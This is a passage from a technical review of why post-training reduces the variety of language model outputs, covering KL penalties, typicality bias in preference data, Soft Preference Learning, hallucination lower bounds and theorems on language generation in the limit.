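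An ordinary KL penalty discourages any departure from the base model, including the removal of wrong answers. In the five-answer example, the filtered distribution has a divergence of 0.69 nats from the base model, even though it is exactly what the developer wants. Huang and colleagues propose a conditional KL penalty, which compares only the relative probabilities of correct answers. Under this penalty, the filtered distribution has a divergence of zero, and the model that always answers y₁ has a divergence of log 5, or 1.61 nats.

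To estimate the penalty, the program calculates log [Q(y)/Q₀(y)] for each correct sample and subtracts the average over the correct samples for the same problem. Answers whose probability has grown more than average relative to Q₀ lose some reward, and those whose probability has grown less receive extra. If fewer than two samples are correct, the penalty is zero, so hard problems get little protection.

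They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO on competition mathematics for up to 20 passes through the data. A conditional penalty of strength 1 preserved the variety of correct answers about as well as an ordinary penalty of 0.3, and gave consistently higher accuracy. Training without a penalty gave higher accuracy on problems similar to the training set, but coverage collapsed on a much harder set. The conditional penalty didn't preserve the proportions perfectly, because the network shares its parameters across answers, so a change to one affects others.

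Huang and colleagues also measured entropy separately for correct and wrong answers. It was usually several times higher for the wrong ones, so entropy may fall during reinforcement learning simply because the model gets more answers right.

### When reverse KL works better

The evidence for forward KL extends beyond work on formal proofs. *TMPO* (2026) uses it to train image generators towards a tilted target over a group of samples. The paper proves that if the forward divergence is below δ, no sample's probability differs from its target by more than √(δ/2). This bound is loose for rare outputs. At δ = 0.02 it allows an error of 0.1, which is more than a rare output's entire probability.

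Other comparisons favor reverse KL. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) tried both directions as a penalty while training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics, and reverse KL gave better results. The paper suggests this is because forward KL kept more entropy than mathematical reasoning needs. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) used the divergence in preference training to limit how far each update could move the model. Forward KL prevented very damaging updates but restricted exploration too much, and reverse KL led to higher rewards.

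*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found the opposite, that forward KL worked clearly better. Its reference was a version of the current model adjusted to protect unlikely but potentially useful tokens. Reverse KL forced the model to match this rough reference closely, while forward KL only discouraged it from dropping tokens that had reasonable probability under the reference.

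These three studies compare penalties for moving away from a reference model, whereas the α-divergence experiment compares ways of training towards a target with the wrong answers removed. A reference model usually makes mistakes, and a forward-KL penalty towards it grows without limit as the trained model's probability of any of those wrong answers approaches zero. The penalty therefore preserves errors as well as variety. Forward KL towards the filtered distribution covers only correct answers, so it does not penalize the model for dropping wrong ones.

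## Do human preference data push models towards typical text?

No program can check whether a joke is funny or a summary is helpful. For such tasks, developers ask people which of several outputs is better and train the model on their choices. People like the resulting outputs more, but the outputs also become more alike. One proposed cause is that raters favor familiar text.

### From comparisons to a target

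*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) used a procedure that later became standard as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model writes several outputs for a prompt, and a person picks the best. Developers then train a second network, called a reward model, to score outputs so that the scores predict these choices. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's average score, with a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model.

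For two outputs y and y′, the reward model usually assumes that

P(a person prefers y to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Fitting r means maximising the likelihood of the choices. If 80% of people prefer one response to another, the fitted rewards of the two differ by log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. The difference depends on the size of the majority, so a slight improvement that everyone notices counts for more than a large one that divides people. The target of the last step is again the tilted distribution, Q₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β), normalised, where Q₀ is the starting model.

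Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved the formula for the target to get the reward:

r(y) = β log [Q(y) / Q₀(y)] + β log Z.

The unknown Z is the same for both outputs, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The model's own probabilities can then take the place of the rewards, and the loss for a pair in which a person preferred y is

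−log σ( β log [Q(y)/Q₀(y)] − β log [Q(y′)/Q₀(y′)] ).

This is again likelihood training, but on people's choices instead of text. In theory it has the same target as RLHF, and it needs no sampling during training.

Models trained with either method also learn the raters' shortcuts. Ziegler and colleagues trained summarisation models on 60,000 comparisons, and the models mostly copied whole sentences from the article. Raters preferred these summaries to ones written by people, though not to the article's first three sentences. The team suspected that some raters checked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy.

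### A taste for the familiar

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that one such shortcut is enough to cause mode collapse. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process, and to believe it more readily. A base model's log-probability is a rough measure of how familiar a text is, so the team modelled the reward as

r(y) = true quality of y + α · log Q₀(y),

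where α is the strength of the typicality bias. Putting this into the tilted distribution gives

Q₀(y) · exp( [quality + α log Q₀(y)] / β ) = Q₀(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(quality / β),

because exp((α/β) · log Q₀) is Q₀ to the power α/β. Among equally good outputs, the target is therefore the base distribution raised to the power 1 + α/β. This is the power distribution that other researchers sample from on purpose to solve mathematics problems. With an unbiased reward, equally good outputs would keep their original proportions, as they do with a verifier.

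Suppose a base model tells three equally funny jokes with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the bias α is 0.1:

| Penalty β | Exponent | Joke 1 | Joke 2 | Joke 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| 0.02 | 6 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.004 |

The raters' bias is the same in every row. A weak penalty turns it into a near-certainty.

### How strong is the bias?

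To measure α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a data set in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tested whether the answer with the higher probability under a base model also had the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, and these results are very unlikely to be due to chance. As the difference between an answer's log-probability and that of its alternative rose from one standard deviation below average to one above, the answer's probability of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points.

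In four other data sets, raters preferred the more probable answer 54% to 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. These comparisons didn't control for correctness. GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one of the four data sets, so the tendency isn't limited to human raters.

Equally correct answers can also differ in quality. A clearly written answer may be both more probable and more helpful than a clumsy one, in which case part of the measured α reflects a reasonable preference for good writing.

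A larger problem is that the estimate uses the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total. For an answer of n tokens, the measurement therefore implies an exponent of 1 + α/(βn). With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, this is 1.57 for a ten-token joke but only 1.06 for a 100-token answer, which sharpens the distribution very slightly. At β = 0.01, the 100-token answer would have an exponent of 1.57. The measurements support the direction of the effect, but they don't show that it is strong enough to explain the collapse in long texts.

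### Asking for several answers with probabilities

The same paper proposes a remedy that needs no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of one joke. The paper argues that even a model that has collapsed to its most typical response will then give varied jokes, because a varied set is the most typical response to this request. When asked for US states with probabilities, Claude 4 Sonnet gave a distribution close to the states' frequencies in a large web corpus (KL divergence of 0.12), whereas models asked for one state at a time kept naming California and Texas.

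In creative writing, the method raised an automatic measure of diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer per request | Five answers | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for five jokes at once produced nearly all of the gain. A model writing a list conditions each answer on the earlier ones, so it can easily avoid repetition even if its stated probabilities are meaningless. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the probabilities added little on simple questions with many valid answers. Over the first 100 answers, a plain request for all answers reached 92.4% coverage with Llama 8B and 92.8% with GPT-4o. The original prompt from Zhang and colleagues reached 89.3%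 and 77.6%.

Asking for five poems, with or without probabilities, lowered quality somewhat, but less in larger models. Variants that let the model reason first or spread the request over several turns improved quality in the larger models. Answers to factual questions remained almost always correct. Varied output was also useful as training data. Models fine-tuned on 1,000 synthetic mathematics problems averaged 30.6% on three tests when the problems came from single requests, 34.3% when they came from lists, and 36.1% when they came from lists with probabilities.

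These results show that the trained model retains much of the variety. They don't establish whether the raters caused the loss of variety, because the same request would help whatever the cause.

### Measured losses of diversity

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made the first careful comparison of output diversity after RLHF and after supervised fine-tuning alone, in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts and sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts at temperature 1. RLHF made summaries of the same post much more alike in wording and meaning. A third measure, how often the summaries contradicted one another, showed no clear difference. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike. For instruction following, the team found no meaningful difference in diversity,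 perhaps because their measures suited short texts better.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 finished models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each. They measured the similarity of answers with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, on a scale where identical texts score 1. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, at 0.71 to 0.82 on average. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

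Answers to unrelated questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but that baseline is too low for two answers to the same question, which share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured pairs of answers that gave different ideas for the same question. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all of their similarity. Human answers to the same questions would show how much of the remaining similarity is unusual, but nobody has collected them.

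Schaeffer and colleagues also rechecked the best-known example, metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues had described two clusters of answers, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In a larger set of Jiang and colleagues' data, 90% of answers compared time to a river, only 3% mentioned weaving, and the rest were spread over many rarer images. Time was also among the topics with the least varied answers of the 12 that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. Models' answers do concentrate, but usually less severely than this example suggests. Both studies looked at finished models, so their results don't show which stage of training is responsible.

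### Raters, data or optimiser?

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* tracked the 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 through each stage of post-training. Olmo 3 Think was trained on the reasoning of two teacher models, and Olmo 3 Instruct on a broader mix of sources. RL-Zero was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The table shows the change in diversity of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

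| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

In both models that went through all three stages, supervised fine-tuning removed the most diversity. The narrowness of the data seems to matter more than the stage, because Instruct started from the narrowed Think model and regained about 40% of the lost diversity when it trained on broader data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) similarly found that supervised fine-tuning has no built-in bias towards collapse and can raise or lower a model's diversity towards that of the data.

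Zhang and colleagues found similar results. In the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, the diversity of poems was 45.4% before fine-tuning, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference training with DPO. Preference training nearly halved the remaining diversity, but supervised fine-tuning had removed more.

Think and Instruct traded some of their diversity for better output. Both lost 63% of the base model's diversity in story writing, but a language model judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept 93% of the diversity and won only about half of these comparisons, as one would expect from training that never rewarded good stories. Its retained diversity is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless.

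The optimisation method can make a model's output less varied even if raters don't prefer familiar text. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) considers a case where 80% of raters prefer one of two answers to which the base model gives equal probability. The training target multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by (0.8/0.2)^(1/β). Developers typically choose β between 0.01 and 0.1. At β = 0.1 the factor is about a million, so the trained model should give the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. With a 55% majority and the same β, it should give that answer 88% of the time.

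The raters and the method are complementary explanations, since the exponent 1 + α/β includes both. The raters' bias determines which outputs gain probability, and the weak penalty determines how much they gain. Any other slight majority preference, such as for one of two synonyms, grows in the same way.

Kirk and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty lowered the diversity of summaries further and also made them worse, which doesn't fit either account. If training reached the distribution in the formula, a stronger penalty should preserve more of the starting model's variety. The result suggests that their model ended up far from that distribution, so the path of training must matter too.

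### Separating entropy from closeness

Like any KL divergence, the penalty is a cross-entropy minus an entropy, so it does two jobs: it discourages text that the base model finds unlikely, and it encourages variety. Normally both terms have the weight β. Slocum and colleagues gave the entropy a separate weight, here called h, in a method they named Soft Preference Learning. The target becomes

Q₀(y)^(β/h) · exp(r(y)/h), normalised.

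This is the ordinary target sampled at a temperature of h/β, with the temperature applied to whole sequences instead of single tokens. A version for direct training changes only the DPO loss, to

−log σ( h log [Q(y)/Q(y′)] − β log [Q₀(y)/Q₀(y′)] ).

For the two equally likely answers with an 80% majority, and β = 0.1:

| Entropy weight h | Share of the majority's answer | Exponent on the base model |
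|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary DPO) | 99.9999% | 1 |
| 0.2 | 99.9% | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 94% | 0.2 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.1 |

At h = 1, the model's answers match the raters' preferences exactly, but the last column shows the drawback. With an exponent of 0.1, a nonsensical answer that was a million times less likely than a sensible one is now only four times less likely, unless the reward penalizes it. The reward then has to rule out nearly all bad text by itself.

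In experiments with Mistral-7B, quality began to suffer at high h, and the best results came from values of h between those that give ordinary DPO and proportional representation. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the preference data used here. Such disagreement is partly random error, so exaggerating the majority preference somewhat also removes noise.

Soft Preference Learning was a better way to add variety than raising the sampling temperature. When asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor, the DPO model often called her Dr. Amelia. At a token-level temperature of 1.4 the names varied, but some stories turned into fragments of code. Soft Preference Learning with h/β = 2 gave similar variety with much less loss of quality. It also solved more hard mathematics problems when allowed repeated attempts.

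The entropy weight could also cancel typicality bias. Adding the bias to the reward changes the exponent on the base model to (α + β)/h, which is 1 when h = α + β. In the example with three jokes, where α = β = 0.1, setting h = 0.2 would restore the original probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. But true quality would count for half as much, so an answer whose quality is 0.5 higher would have its odds multiplied by 12 instead of 148.

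### Rewarding rare good answers

Other methods change which answers count as preferred. According to the survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), DivPO selects training pairs so that the model keeps producing rare but high-quality answers, another method gives unusual answers more weight in the loss, and CRPO adds rewards for novelty and surprise. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that act in several steps, training them to keep several successful courses of action.

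It also describes versions of DPO that allow ties. Without ties, one of two equally good answers has to be labeled the winner in the data, and the DPO loss keeps falling as the model's preference for that answer approaches certainty.

Selecting rare answers is safe only if the scores reliably separate good answers from bad ones, and a reward model with typicality bias tends to score good but unusual answers too low. Variety matters most where people's tastes differ, and Jiang and colleagues found that reward models matched human ratings less well in those cases, even when the answers were of similar overall quality.

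An explicit bonus for rarity, like the one described earlier for correct answers, has a different problem, because the weak penalties in common use leave little margin for error in its size. A bonus of δ · log(1/Q₀(y)) changes the exponent on the base model to 1 + (α − δ)/β, so setting δ equal to the bias α restores the base model's proportions. But at β = 0.01, setting δ too high by just 0.01 reduces the exponent to 0, which makes all equally good answers equally likely, including rambling ones.

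## Must a more reliable model be less varied?

A more reliable model need not be less varied if a perfect verifier filters its outputs, because the filter removes only invalid answers and leaves the valid ones in their original proportions. But a model that learns only from examples must infer which new outputs are valid. Some theorists have asked how often such a model must produce falsehoods even if its training data contain none. Others have asked whether a generator can avoid every invalid output and still be able to produce every valid one.

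### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. No rule connects these facts, so a model can't infer the ones missing from its training data. The argument has three steps:

1. If 20% of the statements in a large random sample appear exactly once, about 20% of further statements from the same source will be new. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.
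2. A model is calibrated if, among statements to which it gives the same probability, the average frequency in the source equals that probability. Such a model has to leave roughly 20% of its probability for statements it has never seen.
3. Unseen truths and unseen falsehoods look alike to the model, and the falsehoods are far more numerous. Nearly all of the 20% therefore goes to falsehoods.

The exact bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

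hallucination rate ≥ share of one-off facts − miscalibration − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ) / n).

Here n is the number of training statements, e^(−s) is the largest possible ratio of true to false statements, and miscalibration is the total variation distance between the model and a calibrated version of it. Suppose 200,000 of a million training statements appear once, and there are a million falsehoods for every truth. At 99% confidence, the last two terms add up to less than 0.007, so a perfectly calibrated model must hallucinate at least 19% of the time.

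The bound does not explain errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, or errors about facts that appear many times in the training data. Kalai and Vempala point out that publication titles usually do appear many times, so the invented references for which language models became notorious must have another cause, such as limited capacity.

A miscalibrated model can also avoid the bound. If a model produces only statements from its training data, in their original proportions, its miscalibration is about 0.2 and it never hallucinates. It omits the unseen 20% of true statements, but no model could have distinguished those from false ones. In this setting, almost all the variety that a reliable model gives up consists of false statements.

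### Generating compared with recognising

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to models that receive prompts and can answer "I don't know". They do this by turning the model into a classifier. Imagine a test set in which half of the texts are valid ones from the data and half are errors, drawn evenly from E possible errors. The classifier accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. Both kinds of mistake reveal errors in the model's own output:

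- If the classifier accepts a fraction a of all possible errors, the model produces those errors with a total probability of at least a, since each has a probability above 1/E.
- If the classifier rejects valid texts that make up a fraction b of the data, a calibrated model gives the rejected texts a total probability of at least b. The V valid texts can account for at most V/E of this, so the rest goes to errors.

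The classifier's own error rate is (a + b)/2, which gives

model's error rate ≥ 2 × classifier's error rate − V/E − miscalibration.

Miscalibration here is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to the accepted texts and their total probability in the data. Likelihood training keeps this difference small, because otherwise scaling the probabilities of all accepted texts up or down would reduce the loss.

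The earlier result follows as a special case because no classifier can recognise a birthday it has never seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The new theorem needs more data to guarantee this. With perfect calibration, it guarantees an error rate of at least 18% for 100 million training examples, but only 8% for a million.

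### The option of not answering

A model that answers from a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. They argue that it persists after further training partly because of how developers test models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed give no credit for abstaining, so guessing can only raise a model's score.

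"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question and giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the paper gives 2, which doesn't match its formula). A model that is 60% sure would then lose 0.6 points on average by answering, while one that is 80% sure would gain 0.2.

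Abstaining sacrifices useful variety when someone can check many answers. A model that guesses an unknown birthday at random is right once in 365 attempts on average, and its pass@365, the chance that at least one of 365 attempts is right, is 63%. A model that always abstains has a pass@365 of zero. Someone who asks once therefore loses almost nothing if the model abstains, but someone who could check 365 guesses loses a 63% chance of finding the right one.

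Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, object that giving up calibration isn't enough. They assume that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. If a model gives unseen statements a total probability u, then with probability at least 1 − δ its hallucination rate is at least

u · (1 − K / (δM)),

where K is the maximum number of true statements and M is the number of unseen ones. With a million truths, a trillion unseen statements and 99% confidence, at least 99.99% of the probability on new statements goes to falsehoods. Only a model that never produces anything new avoids hallucination entirely, and a larger training set doesn't change that.

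This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption, which rules out learning any pattern that separates new truths from new falsehoods. A model that has learned to add can produce correct sums it has never seen. The same is true of programs, proofs and stories, since many new ones are also valid. The theorem applies to models stating unrelated facts, and it doesn't show that originality and reliability conflict in other cases.

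### Testing the bound

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested these ideas on models whose training facts they controlled. They began with simple models that predict each item in a film record from the previous item alone. As the share of facts that appeared only once in training rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%.

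They then deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating some training examples. T5-small, an older language model, trained on invented biographies, 5% of which counted ten times during the last third of training. Its hallucination rate fell by about 40%, but its accuracy on direct questions levelled off, while a model trained without the repetition kept improving slightly. In two GPT-2 models, repetition at the end of training increased hallucination, but repetition at the start reduced it by 8 to 10%.

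Miao and Kearns didn't measure variety, though they warn that a model may come to favor the repeated facts. This effect could be large. Under the weighted-target formula, examples that make up 5% of the data make up about 34% of the target if each is counted ten times. Some of the gain in reliability may therefore come from repeating a small set of biographies.

### Learning valid strings from examples

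In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) study a problem without probabilities. They define a language as any infinite set of valid strings. The generator has a list of candidate languages, possibly infinite, that is guaranteed to include the target. An adversary reveals the target's strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string appears eventually.

After each example, the generator outputs a string that the adversary hasn't shown. It gets no feedback on whether the string is valid. The generator succeeds if, from some point on, all its outputs are valid.

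Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that one algorithm succeeds for every countable collection of languages, meaning any that can be arranged in a numbered list. This was surprising because Gold had shown in 1967 that for many simple collections, no algorithm can do the harder task of reliably identifying the target language, however many examples it sees.

Suppose the target is either all the integers or all the integers from some starting point upwards. After seeing 7, 12 and 9, the generator can safely output 13, because every possible target that contains 7 also contains 13. It can keep producing larger numbers forever without knowing where the target starts. But it never produces a number below 7 that the adversary hasn't shown, even if the target contains infinitely many such numbers.

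The general algorithm has the same weakness. It keeps its outputs valid by choosing narrower and narrower candidates, so it may end up producing only a tiny part of the target. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this to mode collapse.

### Why full breadth is harder

A generator has full breadth if it can produce every valid string that it hasn't yet seen. To study this, researchers let the generator choose a whole set of possible outputs after each example. In the example with integers, an adversary can prevent any generator from combining full breadth with validity:

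1. Show 0, 1, 2 and so on until the generator's set is exactly the unseen numbers from 0 upwards. If that never happens, the generator has failed on the target "0 upwards".
2. Show −1, then continue upwards until the generator's set is exactly the unseen numbers from −1 upwards.
3. Continue in this way with −2, −3 and so on.

If the process never stops, the adversary eventually shows every integer, so the target is all the integers. But the generator is wrong infinitely often, because it keeps leaving out the lower numbers. This happens because the generator can learn from valid examples that its guess is too narrow, but never that it is too broad.

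*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proved that if no algorithm can identify the target in a collection, no generator in a broad class can achieve both validity and full breadth. The class includes every model that generates text token by token, and the result holds even when the examples are random samples instead of an adversary's choices. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) found a collection for which no generator of any kind can achieve both. A later paper, *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (Kalavasis and colleagues, 2024), extended the impossibility to all generators and all collections whose targets can't be identified. One such collection is the regular languages, which are far simpler than human languages.

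### What invalid examples add

Now suppose the adversary eventually shows every possible string with a correct label, "valid" or "invalid". The generator can pick the first candidate on its list that agrees with all the labels so far. Any wrong candidate before the target differs from it on at least one string, whose label will eventually rule that candidate out. The generator therefore settles on the target and can produce every valid string.

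This argument also goes back to Gold. Kalavasis and colleagues use it to show that a model can achieve both validity and full breadth for every countable collection if it has access to invalid examples. They see this as a theoretical reason to train models on feedback after pretraining.

Labels such as "good" and "bad" supply invalid examples, as does a verifier that rejects some of a model's outputs. The verifier has the advantage of catching the model's own mistakes, which show where it treats invalid text as valid. Removing bad text from the training data discards the invalid examples, while training a model conditioned on the labels keeps them. But the theorem assumes that the labels are never wrong and eventually cover every string, whereas real labels are noisy and cover a tiny fraction of possible texts.

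Invalid examples also help much less with arbitrary facts. Ruling out March 3 as someone's birthday still leaves 364 possible dates, while a single valid example gives the right one. Feedback can teach a model to abstain when it hasn't learned a birthday, but it is a very slow way to teach the birthday itself.

### Settling for less than full breadth

A generator has approximate breadth if it misses only finitely many valid strings. Suppose the target contains all the positive integers except at most one. No generator can achieve full breadth here, because if 57 hasn't appeared, it may be invalid or may appear later. But a generator that can output every unseen number above n after n examples will eventually exclude any invalid number, and at each step it misses only finitely many valid ones.

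This generator never stops changing its set of possible outputs. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that if the set has to stop changing, as it does when developers finish training a model, approximate breadth is exactly as hard to achieve as full breadth. Even without that requirement, approximate breadth is impossible for many collections, including the regular languages and the example with starting points.

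Kleinberg and Wei introduced a less strict measure of breadth, density. It is the share of the target's strings, taken in a fixed order such as shortest first, that the generator ever outputs. Their algorithm makes only finitely many errors and still achieves a density of at least one half for every countable collection. No algorithm can guarantee more, because the adversary can always show half of the strings first. By this measure, requiring validity does not reduce breadth. However, density counts everything a generator outputs over unlimited time, while it continues to learn.

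*A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (Ganju, McVoy and colleagues, 2026) adds deadlines, so that a string counts only if the generator produces it early enough for its place in the order. The conflict between reliability and variety then returns, because for some collections of languages, every generator that eventually stops making errors can have a density of zero, however generous the deadlines. An adversary can show strings from a small language for a very long time before revealing that the target is larger, and a generator that avoids all errors has to stay within the small language until then.

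Allowing a few errors solves the problem, because the generator can then test whether the target is larger than it seems. If the deadlines grow faster than linearly with a string's position, a generator can restore the density to one half with an error rate that shrinks towards zero. For example, if the string in position i is due by step i², the number of errors has to grow slightly faster than the square root of the number of outputs, which is 1,000 for a million outputs.

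### Permitted error rates

Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, study generators that may keep making errors forever at a limited rate. They prove that for any error rate above zero and any density (the measure of breadth) up to one half, there is a collection for which a generator can achieve exactly those values but can't improve either one, even by accepting a worse value for the other.

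Such collections must be uncountable, meaning too large to arrange in a numbered list, because Kleinberg and Wei's algorithm handles every countable one. This makes the result less relevant in practice, because there are only countably many computer programs, so any collection of validity rules that programs can check is countable.

Panigrahi and colleagues also point out that repetition can make an error rate misleading. If a generator gives the same correct answer 99% of the time and a new wrong answer otherwise, its error rate is 1%, but almost all of its distinct outputs are wrong. They found the same limits when they required every output to be new.

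### From the theorems to trained models

In the theorems on breadth, a string counts as a possible output however small its probability is, so every softmax model has full breadth but can also output invalid strings. The theorems are more informative about models that cut off unlikely outputs, because they show how hard it is to place the cut-off exactly right.

*PAC Learning to Sample* (2026) moves closer to practice by defining reliability and breadth as rates. Either goal is trivial by itself, since a sampler that repeats its training examples makes no errors and one that can output anything has full breadth. For samplers that the paper calls balanced, achieving both is as hard as learning the true distribution, because any sampler that does so must be close to that distribution in total variation.

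The impossibility results also require infinitely many candidate languages. If the collection is finite, an algorithm can always identify the target language eventually, and can then combine validity with full breadth. Real models have a maximum output length, so there are only finitely many possible texts and sets of valid texts. But there are so many sets that no realistic amount of data could rule out all the wrong ones. Learning where validity ends from valid examples alone is therefore a real difficulty, though the theorems can't be used to predict how often a particular model will fail.

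Computation is another limit. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm may need arbitrarily many examples before it stops making errors. Charikar and Pabbaraju prove that every countable collection has a generator for which the number of different examples needed depends only on the target, not on the order in which examples appear. However, no algorithm can achieve this just by checking whether particular strings belong to particular candidates, even when there are only two.

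A model can still become both more reliable and more diverse. The theorems limit how close a model can get to perfection on both, and most real models are far from that limit. Training at low α improved reliability and diversity on formal proofs, where a verifier supplied the invalid examples. Limiting guidance to medium noise levels improved both for images, without any new information.

The calibration bound also does not rule out improvement after pretraining. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards, which Kalai and Vempala consider consistent with their theory. This is only indirect evidence, because calibration over four options differs from calibration over all possible statements.

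Researchers know little about how much variety a model must lose for a given gain in reliability. Kalavasis and colleagues list a version of this as an open problem, asking for the smallest share of the target's probability that a generator must miss if it may make errors at a fixed rate.
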